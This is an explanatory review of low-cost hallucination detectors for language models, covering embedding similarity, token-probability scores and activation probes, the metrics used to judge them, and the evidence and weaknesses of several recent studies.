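# Cheap hallucination detectors for language models: how accurate they are and when they are worth using as a first filter

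## What is a cheap hallucination detector, and what is it measured against?

A hallucination detector is a program that estimates whether a language model's answer contains a hallucination, meaning content that is false or that the source text given to the model does not support. These errors are hard for readers to spot because they are written as fluently as the rest of the answer. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, that the mistakes of older, less fluent models were easier to notice.

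A cheap hallucination detector checks a language model's answer without generating more answers or calling a large model, so it adds little to the cost of producing the answer. More thorough checks, such as generating the answer several more times and comparing the results, having a second large model judge it, or looking up every claim, can cost more than producing the answer. Common cheap designs compare embeddings (vectors that represent texts, with texts of similar content close together), run a probe (a small classifier trained on the language model's internal activations), or run an entailment model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or neither.

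### Two standards for a wrong answer

Suppose a user asks about the Eiffel Tower, and a search system gives the model a document with a misprint: "The Eiffel Tower, an iron structure, opened in 1899." The model answers, "The Eiffel Tower in Paris opened in 1899." If a detector checks this answer against the document, it should accept the date but flag "in Paris", because the document never mentions the city. If it checks the answer against real-world facts, it should accept "in Paris" but flag the date, because the tower opened in 1889. A detector built for one kind of check can therefore pass words that the other kind should catch.

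Researchers call agreement with the supplied source faithfulness, and agreement with the world factuality. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopted this distinction from earlier work on summarization, and noted that some researchers had used "factual" to mean "consistent with the source". *FaithBench* (2024), a set of model-written summaries for testing detectors, illustrates the difference with a passage that says water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odorless is a hallucination, even though it is true.

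Which standard applies depends on the task. For summaries, and for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the model answers from documents that a search has supplied, the standard is usually the source. When a question comes with no documents, the answer can only be checked against facts about the world. If there is a source, the detector can compare the output with it, using embeddings or an entailment model. Otherwise, it has to fetch evidence or rely on signs of uncertainty, such as low probabilities or answers that change from one attempt to the next. In *Mycelium*, a review of detectors and the benchmarks that test them, Belikova and Rykov (2026) caution that consistency between answers is only an indirect proxy for factual support.

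Researchers most often mix up the two standards when they build a test set. They usually have a model answer quiz questions, then use software to compare each answer with a short reference answer. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) state the two rules that such software might follow. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is hallucinated if it contains any claim that contradicts the reference, or any specific claim (a date, a name, a number) that is untrue.

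The faithfulness and correctness rules agree on most answers, but they differ when a correct answer adds a true detail that isn't in the reference. If the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the reference is "Jane Austen", then "Jane Austen, who published it in 1813" counts as a hallucination under the faithfulness rule but not under the correctness rule. Valjakka and colleagues compared automatic labels with human labels on 900 answers from three small open models. Automatic labelers that approximated strict faithfulness erred mostly by marking sound answers as hallucinated. So a detector's reported accuracy is always measured against a particular labeling rule, which may differ from the one a user has in mind.

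### From a score to a flag

Most detectors output a score rather than a verdict of "right" or "wrong", and a higher score means a higher estimated risk. Someone then picks a threshold, and the detector flags every answer that scores at or above it. The hypothetical example below shows 100 answers, 20 hallucinated and 80 sound, sorted by detector score.

| Score | Hallucinated answers | Sound answers |
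|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and above | 8 | 4 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 4 | 24 |
| Below 0.25 | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags 30 answers, of which 14 are hallucinated and 16 are sound. Recall, which some papers call coverage, is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of sound answers that it flags, 16 of 80, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, 14 of 30, or 47%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that it classifies correctly. Here that is 14 flagged hallucinations plus 64 unflagged sound answers, or 78 of 100 (78%).

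That 78% looks respectable until one notices that a detector which never flags anything would score 80% on the same answers. Accuracy and precision both depend on the base rate, meaning the share of all answers that are hallucinated. Moving the threshold changes every figure at once:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 40% | 5% | 67% | 84% |
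| 0.50 | 70% | 20% | 47% | 78% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 50% | 31% | 58% |

Each row of the table depends on the chosen threshold, so researchers mostly report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores above a randomly chosen sound answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The hallucination scores higher in 1,292 of them, counting each pair in the same score band as half, so the AUROC is about 0.81.

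AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers. A detector whose scores all fell between 0.90 and 0.91 could have a perfect AUROC but be useless until someone used a sample of labelled answers to find the right cut-off in that range. Belikova and Rykov note that detectors based on model uncertainty typically need this kind of calibration. A test then measures the choice of cut-off as well as the detector's scores.

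A detector's score also depends on what counts as one item. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under a single protocol, labels each response as a whole and leaves out responses in which the model declined to answer. Other benchmarks label individual claims or mark the exact words at fault. Belikova and Rykov scored the same prediction against annotations by character, word, entity and sentence, each with its usual metric, and got results from 0.27 to 1.00.

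### The cost ladder

Checks on an answer range from those that take almost no extra work to those that take a great deal. The order below is the usual one, though a check's position can change with the model and the length of the answer.

| Rung | What happens | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover signals | A formula or probe reads numbers that the model computed while writing | Token probabilities or internal states |
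| One small-model call | An embedding, entailment or other small model reads the answer, often beside a source | Text |
| Several further generations | The model answers the same question again, and software measures disagreement | Text, and for some methods token probabilities |
| LLM judge | A large language model gets the answer and a prompt that asks for a verdict | Text |
| Search for evidence | Software looks up documents and checks the answer's claims against them | Text and something to search |
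| Human reader | A person checks the answer, with reference works if necessary | Text and time |

A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every candidate. Detectors can use these leftover probabilities without generating a second answer. Perplexity, one of the oldest scores, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, so an answer made of improbable tokens scores high. Newer detectors learn from the whole sequence of probabilities, and *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) adds information about which tokens the probabilities belong to. Alansari and Luqman say such methods often miss errors that the model produced with high confidence.

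Another way to estimate uncertainty is to sample more answers. Semantic entropy, for example, groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. This requires extra answers, five per question in OpenHalDet, and can miss errors that the model repeats, because the answers don't disagree. In *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026), a model was asked three times which sport Masahito Noto plays and answered baseball each time, although the correct answer is football. Across the paper's four models and three question sets, errors with one dominant repeated answer made up between 16% and 77% of hallucinations.

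With reasoning models, sampling five more answers can cost more than a single call to a judge, which might have been enough. These models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, so each extra answer means paying for another round of it. In its guide to such models, OpenAI puts the hidden reasoning at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response, and bills it as output.

Whoever writes a judge's prompt has to choose between the two standards, faithfulness and factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven judges and found that, for most pairings of judge and answering model, rewording the prompt from faithfulness to factual correctness brought the verdicts closer to the human labels. Searching for evidence can make up for the judge's limited knowledge, but the verdict is only as good as the documents the search returns.

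Automatic labelers and detectors are ultimately judged against human labels, but human annotators don't fully agree with each other either. In the same study, a second annotator independently labeled 300 of the 900 answers. The two annotators' agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is strong agreement, well above what any of the automatic labelers reached with a human annotator.

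### Who can use what

Researchers classify detectors by how much access to the model they need. Black-box methods use only the text, gray-box methods also use token probabilities, and white-box methods use internal states such as activations and attention maps. Of the 16 detectors in OpenHalDet, three are black-box, five are gray-box and eight are white-box. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can use any of them. A customer who uses a closed model through an API (an interface for sending requests from software) can use only the detectors that work with what the vendor returns.

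Vendors have been giving API users less access to token probabilities. In November 2025, *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) could still obtain log-probabilities from OpenAI and DeepSeek, though only for the 20 likeliest tokens at each position. The strongest models no longer provide them, although *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) described token probabilities as commonly available from commercial APIs as late as May 2026. In June 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn log-probabilities from its reasoning endpoints, that Anthropic had never offered them, and that Google had switched them off for Gemini 3.x. No frontier API exposed hidden states. The study tested three closed models, and none of its 13 methods that needed probabilities or internal states could run on them.

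OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, so a customer could presumably get probabilities from them, but only with reasoning turned off. The setting is not available on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

A user can partly get around a closed model's hidden activations by feeding its answer to a separate open model and reading the activations there. Belikova and Rykov say that probes can transfer this way but uncertainty scores generally can't, since they need the probabilities of the model that wrote the answer. They also insist that papers report the substitution, because the activations now reflect how a different model processes the text. The probe also needs more compute, because its signal is no longer a by-product of generating the answer and someone has to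 run a second model to get it.

### When a small classifier is expensive

A probe can be tiny and score an answer with almost no computation, but producing its inputs may take more. EigenScore, one of the white-box detectors in OpenHalDet, measures how consistent the model's hidden states are across several sampled answers. The calculation is light, but the model has to generate those answers first, so the method takes a similar amount of computation to semantic entropy. Semantic entropy probes need only the hidden states of a single answer at run time. However, their training labels are semantic entropy values, so repeated answers must be generated once for the training set.

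A method that needs no extra samples can still require an extra call to the model. Two detectors in OpenHalDet ask the model to state its confidence or to judge whether its own answer is true. Li and colleagues list both as using a single sample and no training, but both send the finished answer back through the same large model.

Storing activations also takes up a lot of space. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model that OpenHalDet tests, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token in each. At two bytes a number, keeping all the activations for a 500-token answer takes about 131 megabytes. To save space, OpenHalDet's default setup keeps only some middle layers and the last few tokens. A detector that reads activations as the model produces them can discard them straight away, but the people training it need to store them.

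Supervised probes also need training answers labeled as hallucinated or sound. In OpenHalDet, a large model did the labeling, and 60% of each dataset was set aside for training. Text-only detectors can need labeled answers too. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained the detector in *Pinocchio* on responses from seven language models, though to check an answer it needs only the target model's text and a single pass through its own network. The labeling and training work per answer shrinks as the detector checks more answers, provided the detector stays valid. White-box signals are often tied to one architecture, layer or checkpoint, so a model update can mean collecting the signals and training the detector again. Li and colleagues therefore include feature preparation and training in their timings, along with scoring, and they found that acquiring the evidence often takes up most of the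 total time.

### Telling answers apart, and being better off for it

AUROC measures how well a detector's scores separate hallucinated answers from sound ones. It doesn't account for prices or consequences, so it can't show on its own whether running the detector is worthwhile. In the invented example of 100 answers, suppose the threshold is 0.50 and a reviewer who makes no mistakes reads only the flagged answers. The reviewer reads 30 answers instead of all 100 and finds 14 of the 20 hallucinations. The other six reach users. That may be an excellent trade for a film-trivia service but probably isn't for a pharmacy, although the AUROC is 0.81 in both cases.

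## How well do embedding-based detectors work?

Comparing embeddings works well for detecting answers about the wrong subject but poorly for detecting errors such as a wrong date. A classifier trained on embeddings can do better, at least on answers similar to its training examples. Researchers have barely tested whether the improvement carries over to other kinds of text.

### Similarity between an answer and its source

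An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred to several thousand. The usual measure of how alike two texts are is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. In a RAG system, the simplest detector embeds the answer and each retrieved document, then flags the answer if its highest cosine with any document is below a threshold.

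A single vector for a long answer can hide one bad sentence among ten good ones, so some detectors compare sentence by sentence. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) gives a formula for this version, where aᵢ is a sentence of the answer and c₁ to cₙ are the sentences of the source:

S(aᵢ) = max over j of sim(aᵢ, cⱼ)

Each answer sentence gets the score of its closest match in the source, and the sentence with the lowest score is the likeliest hallucination.

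Working by sentence doesn't help much when the error is a single detail. Suppose the source contains the sentence "The company's founder died in 2019", and two models answer:

- "The company's founder died in 2009." (wrong)
- "Its founder passed away in 2019." (right)

A very crude embedding could have one position for every word in the language, with a 1 if the sentence contains the word and a 0 if it doesn't. Each of the three sentences has six different words, so each vector has length √6. The wrong answer shares five words with the source, so their cosine is 5/6, or 0.83. The right answer shares only three, so its cosine is 3/6, or 0.50. A detector that flags answers whose cosine falls below a threshold therefore can't flag the wrong answer without also flagging the right one.

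Real embedding models are much better than this at paraphrase. Developers usually train them contrastively, which moves the vectors of related texts together and those of unrelated texts apart. A good model would put "died" close to "passed away" and give the right answer a much higher score than 0.50. But contrastive training provides little reason to separate 2009 from 2019, because both sentences are about the same founder's death and use the same kind of language. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, makes the same argument about the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The answers "Sydney" and "Canberra" should have similar positions relative to the question, since the embedding depends on which words tend to appear together and not on which answer is true.

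### Sinha's experiments

In December 2025 an independent researcher measured how much damage this does. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, combined three scores with equal weight:

- one minus the highest cosine between the answer and any retrieved document;
- one minus the probability, from an entailment model, that the documents support the answer's least supported sentence;
- the share of the answer's content words with no close match in the documents.

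Sinha then used known hallucinations to set a threshold that should flag about 95% of them (conformal calibration), and counted how many sound answers the threshold also flagged.

| Test set | Source of the wrong answers | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Swapped in from other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2 | 94.5% | 87.7% |
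| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

The detector was close to perfect on swapped answers. Hallucinated answers scored 0.493 on average and sound ones 0.110, with no overlap between the two groups. On HaluEval the averages were 0.332 and 0.302, and a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the hallucinations also flagged every sound answer. On RAGTruth the false positive rate was between 85% and 90% for every task and model family.

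Accepting a lower recall didn't help much. On HaluEval, Sinha's detector still flagged every sound answer at 99.0% and 94.3% recall, 99.5% of them at 90.6% recall, and 90.2% of them at 80.6% recall. Flagging answers at random gives a false positive rate equal to the recall, so the detector was somewhat worse than random at these settings. On the swapped answers, its false positive rate stayed at zero from 98.5% recall down to 81.0%.

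None of the three scores did well alone. At about 95% recall on HaluEval, cosine similarity and entailment each flagged 100% of sound answers, and word matching flagged 98%. Sinha also tried a consistency check in the style of SelfCheckGPT, a method that compares several sampled answers. It flagged nothing sound among the swapped answers and everything sound on HaluEval. The other detectors gave these results on HaluEval:

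| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BGE embeddings (a small open model) | 94.3% | 100% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% |
| BGE reranker, which reads answer and document together | 94.9% | 99% |
| Score based on attention patterns | 98.6% | 100% |
| Ensemble of two entailment models | 93.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 67.0% | 7% |

The judge's false positive rate was 7%, but it missed a third of the hallucinations, so its recall was much lower than in the other rows. Sinha therefore estimated the similarity detector's false positive rate at the same 67% recall. It was about 78%, still far above the judge's 7%. The judge cost about two cents for 200 answers.

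### Is the limit fundamental?

Sinha concludes that the failure is "a fundamental property of semantic similarity measures" when applied to the output of modern chat models. This experiment is not enough to support such a broad claim.

Sinha's paper is a single-author preprint, and the answers it tests came from models ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4, all released before 2025. The RAGTruth figure is based on 65 sound answers, and WikiBio had only about 19 in total. Sinha rebuilt the competing detectors in simplified form, which the paper marks with the label "style", so their scores may differ from those of the originals. The judge that the abstract calls GPT-4 was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, and Sinha reports its results only for HaluEval. The paper also contains errors. An appendix gives the judge's false positive rate as 11%, and the conclusion says that the similarity detector's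 rate stays above 90% at every setting, which contradicts the estimate of 78%.

One entailment model flagged all the sound answers in HaluEval as hallucinations, while a pair of entailment models flagged 57% of them at almost the same recall. Some of the failure must therefore come from the choice of model.

Sinha also claims that embedding detectors will get worse as language models improve, because better models make subtler mistakes. In a hand check of 30 examples each from WikiBio and HaluEval, 73% of GPT-3's hallucinations in WikiBio were invented biographical facts, whereas 87% of ChatGPT's in HaluEval were subtle rewordings or inferences. The claim is plausible, but the two sets differ in task as well as model. Within RAGTruth, where the tasks are the same, the false positive rate was 86% for the Llama-2 models and 89% for OpenAI's, too small a difference to show a trend.

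The result that is hardest to reconcile with a fundamental limit comes from the same benchmark. Marín tested plain cosine similarity on 10,000 HaluEval questions and got an AUROC of 0.941. Sinha gives no AUROC, but the HaluEval settings above are compatible with one of about 0.71 at most. The main difference is that Marín compared the answer with the question, while Sinha compared it with the document, though they also used different embedding models. Either way, the embeddings contained a signal that separated HaluEval's wrong answers from its right ones, and Sinha's detector didn't use it.

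That signal may be of little use elsewhere, because ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's wrong answers on request, and text written to order can look different from an unintended error. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) plotted embeddings from three test sets and found that HaluEval's hallucinations stood apart from the sound answers, while hallucinations that models had produced naturally were mixed in with them. *A novel hallucination classification framework* (Zavhorodnii, Dehtiarov and Konovalenko, 2025) also found that fabrications written on request formed a separate cluster, but didn't measure how well a detector would do.

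Marín tried to avoid the problem by having a person write the wrong answers. A non-expert answered 212 questions from memory, in fields from medicine to Python programming. Marín then measured how often the right answer was closer to the question than the wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. The right answer was closer in 88% to 97% of HaluEval pairs, depending on the embedding model, but in only 69% to 78% of pairs with the human answers. Even the lower figures overstate how well a deployed detector would work, because it sees one answer and has no correct one to compare it with.

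According to Marín, embeddings separate right answers from wrong ones better when the mistake brings in vocabulary from another field. A false answer about how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works might describe the repair of misfolded proteins, and the terms from protein chemistry would move its embedding away from where a good answer would be. A false answer about what GROUP BY does in the database language SQL might say that it splits a query across machines, which is just as wrong but uses ordinary database vocabulary. The right answer was closer to the question than the false one in 87.8% of pairs for questions like the CRISPR one, and in 56.9% for questions with a fixed technical form. Only one person wrote the false answers, so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

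TruthfulQA is a harder test because it pairs true answers with popular misconceptions that use the same names and phrasing. Cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.365 on it, which means that the false answers tended to be closer to the question than the true ones. But when Marín trained a logistic regression (a simple classifier that weighs each number in the vector) on the same kind of embeddings, it reached 0.731 on questions held out from training. Marín thinks the classifier learned a writing style, because the true answers in TruthfulQA are longer and more hedged. That seems likely, but Marín didn't rerun the test with matched styles to confirm it.

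Theory and these tests therefore both give good evidence of a blind spot in *untrained similarity*, but that evidence doesn't cover every detector that starts from an embedding. Marín says there is still no formal proof for embedding models in general.

### Comparing several answers with each other

If the source doesn't expose a wrong date, other answers from the same model might. Besta, Paleari and colleagues (2024), in *CHECKEMBED*, built a detector on this idea:

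1. Ask the model the same question k times, with no memory of its earlier answers.
2. Embed each answer as a single vector.
3. Compute the cosine between every pair of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs.
4. Summarise the cosines. A high average with little spread means that the answers agree, and the detector treats them as reliable.

CheckEmbed was tested on WikiBio by measuring how well its scores ranked GPT-3's biographies by factual accuracy, as judged by human annotators. On Spearman's rank correlation, where 100 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation, CheckEmbed scored between 72.6 and 76.2 depending on the embedding model. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT scored 73.8. GPT-4o as a judge scored only 39.4, whereas the judge won easily in Sinha's comparison, so one benchmark can't settle how the methods rank.

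Besta and colleagues found CheckEmbed 30 to 300 times faster than similar methods, but they timed only embedding and comparing the answers, not generating them. As with EigenScore, most of the compute goes into generating the answers. Computing 45 cosines between vectors of 4,096 numbers takes well under a million multiplications, while an 8-billion-parameter language model needs roughly 8 billion to produce a single token. On WikiBio, accuracy levelled off at six to eight answers, and generating that many for every question takes too much compute for CheckEmbed to count as a low-compute detector.

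It also has the same trouble with small errors. Besta and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize legal articles with between one and ten deliberate factual mistakes. The similarity scores became clearly different only when a summary had more than five mistakes, though a lawyer would probably want to know about even one. In another test, on scientific descriptions, a single mistake was enough, so sensitivity to detail depends heavily on the text.

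### Training a classifier on the embeddings

An embedding model that hasn't been trained to detect hallucinations places texts close together if they are generally related. A developer can train it on labelled examples so that it places supported answers close to their source and hallucinated ones further away.

Yamada and Arase (2025), in *Light-Weight Hallucination Detection using Contrastive Learning for Conditional Text Generation*, did this with RoBERTa-base, a small language model with 125 million parameters. Each training example has three texts: a source a, a faithful output p and a hallucinated output n. With distance d defined as one minus the cosine, part of the training loss is:

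loss = max(0, α + d(a, p) − d(a, n))

The main model uses a margin α of 1. If the faithful output is at distance 0.2 from the source and the hallucinated one at 0.3, the loss is 1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, and training adjusts the model to widen the gap. The loss reaches zero only when the hallucinated output is at least 1 further from the source than the faithful one. At the same time, a small classifier on top learns to label the output as faithful or hallucinated, and at run time the detector uses only this classifier.

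Before training, distances from the source were almost identical for faithful and hallucinated outputs, but afterwards the two sets of distances had clearly separate peaks. This is the best evidence that trained detectors can work even when raw cosine similarity fails.

Yamada and Arase tested the classifier on RAGTruth and reported F1, which combines precision and recall into one number (their harmonic mean) and is low if either is low. Over all tasks:

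| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with the distance loss | 59.8% | 83.1% | 69.5% | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa without it | 78.3% | 58.2% | 66.8% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.3% | 57.3% | 68.8% | 2.01 |

The small model matches GPT-4o's F1 score in about 1/67 of the time, which is impressive for its size. Despite the tie, it finds more hallucinations than GPT-4o and raises many more false alarms.

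The average also hides large differences between tasks. The classifier did best on descriptions written from structured restaurant data, with an F1 of 85.5%. More than 60% of those outputs contained hallucinations, though, so a detector that flagged everything would already have scored at least 75%. On news summaries the classifier scored 41.4% and GPT-4o 63.6%. The authors suggest that comparing a long article closely with a short summary may be too hard for a model of this size. (Their question-answering results are difficult to use, because the printed F1 of 60.4% doesn't follow from the printed precision and recall.)

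Results also varied with the model that wrote the text. F1 was 77.0% on outputs from Llama-2-7B and 16.3% on outputs from GPT-4. GPT-4 produced only 35 of the hallucinated outputs, and F1 tends to fall when hallucinations are rare, so the lower score doesn't prove that GPT-4's errors were subtler. GPT-4o did no better when it judged GPT-4's outputs, with an F1 of 14.3%. The GPT-4 result is probably the more relevant one for checking a current model.

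It is unclear whether this detector compares embeddings. The paper's formula joins separate embeddings of the source and the output, but its prompt template puts both texts into a single input. If RoBERTa reads them together, it can directly compare a date in the output with the date in the source, which makes the detector more like the small text-checking models than like cosine similarity.

Marín proposes a much lighter form of training that needs no hallucinated examples. The method takes a set of questions with answers known to be sound, computes the direction from each question's embedding to its answer's, and averages these directions. A new answer gets a high score if its direction is close to the average. On ExpertQA, a set of claims that specialists had checked in their own fields, the method's AUROC was about 0.70, which was 0.243 higher than an entailment model's. On WikiBio its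 AUROC was 0.131 lower than the entailment model's, and on TruthfulQA, with test questions held out, it was close to guessing at 0.535.

### Following the embedding from token to token

The detectors described so far reduce a whole text or sentence to one vector. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* keeps a vector for every token and examines how each vector leads to the next. The idea is that this sequence of vectors develops slightly differently in hallucinated and factual text.

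To fit the detector, the researchers run labelled answers through an embedding model, reduce each token's vector to its 500 most informative dimensions, and add products of some of these numbers so that a linear formula can capture curved patterns. Call the result z. They then find the matrix A that best predicts each token from the one before it:

zₖ₊₁ ≈ A zₖ

They do this twice, once with factual answers and once with hallucinated ones, which gives two predictors. The detector runs a new answer through both. For each predictor, it squares the prediction errors over all tokens, adds them up and takes the square root. Then it subtracts the factual total from the hallucination total. If the totals are 7.4 for the factual predictor and 7.0 for the hallucination predictor, the score is −0.4, which means the answer moves more like a hallucination. The detector flags answers that score below a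 chosen threshold.

This method works from a single answer, without a source or access to the model that wrote it. The researchers tried five embedding models on three test sets and reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinations and the share of sound answers that the detector classifies correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test set | Balanced accuracy, lowest to highest of five embedding models |
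|---|---|
| HaluEval summaries | 80.1% to 99.3% |
| FELM (science, maths, reasoning, writing and world knowledge) | 63.5% to 68.4% |
| WikiBio | 65.2% to 69.3% |

On HaluEval, the detector's AUROC was 0.999 with Llama-3 as the embedding model, which would make it one of the best detectors of any kind. With the smallest model, Jina-v5-Nano, the AUROC was 0.877, rising to 0.966 for summaries of at least 150 tokens. The near-perfect score most likely means that the detector recognizes how ChatGPT writes when told to hallucinate. It never sees the source, so it has no obvious way of knowing whether a summary is faithful to it. The fall to under 70% on the other two sets also suggests this explanation.

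On FELM, the method's best balanced accuracy was 68.4%, slightly above the 67.1% of a March 2023 version of GPT-4, although GPT-4 had a better F1. On WikiBio, the method detected non-factual sentences a little better than SelfCheckGPT, which needs several extra answers. Its area under the precision-recall curve was between 82.2% and 85.3%, compared with 82.0% for SelfCheckGPT and 73.0% for guessing.

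These gains are small and come from small test sets of 32 biographies from WikiBio and 100 items from FELM. The researchers also reported balanced accuracy and F1 at the threshold that maximized each, so a user who has to fix the threshold in advance should expect lower scores. The strongest results came from embedding models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about the size of many models that people use to write answers, so "low-cost" better describes Jina, which has 30 million.

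### What happens on an unfamiliar domain

There seems to be little published evidence on how well detectors trained on text embeddings work on material unlike their training data, such as questions about tax when the detector was trained on restaurant descriptions and news summaries. Yamada and Arase trained and tested on the same three tasks of RAGTruth. The dynamical-system researchers fitted new predictors for each test set and never tried predictors from one set on another.

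They did test a different kind of change, keeping the fitted predictors but swapping the embedding model. On HaluEval, balanced accuracy fell from 80.1–99.3% to 49.4–63.0%. A vendor's update to an embedding model could therefore break such a detector until someone refits it.

Alansari and Luqman warn that embedding-based detection can get worse in unfamiliar domains and in languages with little training data, but they give no figures. The closest measurements come from detectors that read the language model's internal states. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2026), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, found that many scores of this kind shift substantially between domains, such as from mathematics to other questions. When they mixed several domains, a simple correction for the domain raised AUROC by 34 points, which gives an idea of how much the shifts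 had lowered it.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends tuning every detector on one dataset and testing it on another, such as tuning on the reading-comprehension set SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth, and comparing it with very simple classifiers. Its authors knew of no detector based purely on internal activations that had been tested this way. Text embeddings are different inputs and may transfer better or worse. Until someone runs the same test on them, an F1 of 69.5% on RAGTruth is evidence only of how well they work on that dataset.

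## How well do token probabilities and internal-state probes work?

Token probabilities detect hallucinations fairly well in short factual answers but only weakly in long ones. Probes trained on a model's internal activations usually do better. But at a false positive rate of 10%, even the best probes tested on long answers miss more than a quarter of the invented names and dates.

### Token probabilities

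Suppose a model says of the Eiffel Tower, "It opened in 1899", and each word is one token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| opened | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| in | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 1899 | 0.10 | −2.30 |

The mean log-probability is −2.68 / 4 = −0.67, and the perplexity is e^0.67, or just under 2. An answer whose four tokens each had a probability of 0.50 would have a perplexity of exactly 2. The average therefore barely distinguishes one very doubtful date from mild doubt about every token. The date would affect the average even less in a longer answer. In a 100-token answer whose other tokens all had a probability of 0.90, it would raise the perplexity only from 1.11 to 1.14.

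Some detectors therefore use more than the average. In *Detecting Hallucinations in LLM Responses Using Token-Level Log-Probability Signals*, Eliseev and Maksimova (2026) also recorded each answer's lowest log-probability, the spread of the values, and the share of tokens below −5 (a probability of about 0.7%). They fed these numbers and weighted word counts into a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It reached an AUROC of 0.88 on answers from Mistral 7B, a model from 2023.

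That figure probably overstates how well the method works. To shrink their dataset, Eliseev and Maksimova kept up to four answers per question, including those with the highest and lowest values of a risk score computed from the same log-probabilities. This selection overrepresents extreme cases, which are easier to tell apart. The labels came from a judge model combined with an embedding comparison, not from people.

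A false name can also have a high probability. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give the example "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of Niger." Tiztoutine is in Morocco, which is a kingdom. Once the model has written "the republic of", "Morocco" would be incorrect, and the name of a real African republic becomes a likely next word. The mistake began a few tokens earlier, so the probability may not drop at "Niger".

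The probability of a correct answer can also be split among many phrasings. If five correct sentences have a probability of 12% each and one false sentence has 20%, the false one is the most likely sentence, even though the correct ones add up to 60%. Azaria and Mitchell add that a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are. A true statement about an obscure village can therefore have a lower probability than a false one about Paris.

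### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and at each token every layer produces an activation, a vector of several thousand numbers. The next-token probabilities come only from the end of this process. A probe looks for signs of error in the activations themselves:

1. Run the model on a question and its answer.
2. Save the activation h at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer.
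3. Repeat this for many answers labelled as hallucinated or sound.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which finds a weight for each number in h (together, the vector w) and a constant b.
5. Try several layers and keep the one that works best on answers left out of the fitting.

For a new answer, the estimated probability of a hallucination is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

If h had only three numbers, it might be (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), with w = (0.8, 0.4, −0.6) and b = −0.5. Then w · h + b = 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4, and p is about 0.60. A real activation with 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 multiplications, so the probe adds almost no computation if the model is already running.

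Azaria and Mitchell's detector, SAPLMA, was an early version of this idea that used a small neural network instead of logistic regression. They wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by filling in templates from tables. For example, they made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by replacing the 1 with 34 from another row. They trained SAPLMA on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by memorizing facts about chemical elements.

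Half of the sentences were true, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. SAPLMA's accuracy averaged 71% with Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2-7b. With OPT, the best of the five layers tested was the 20th of 32, and the last layer gave only 64%. Even at the 20th layer, accuracy ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities.

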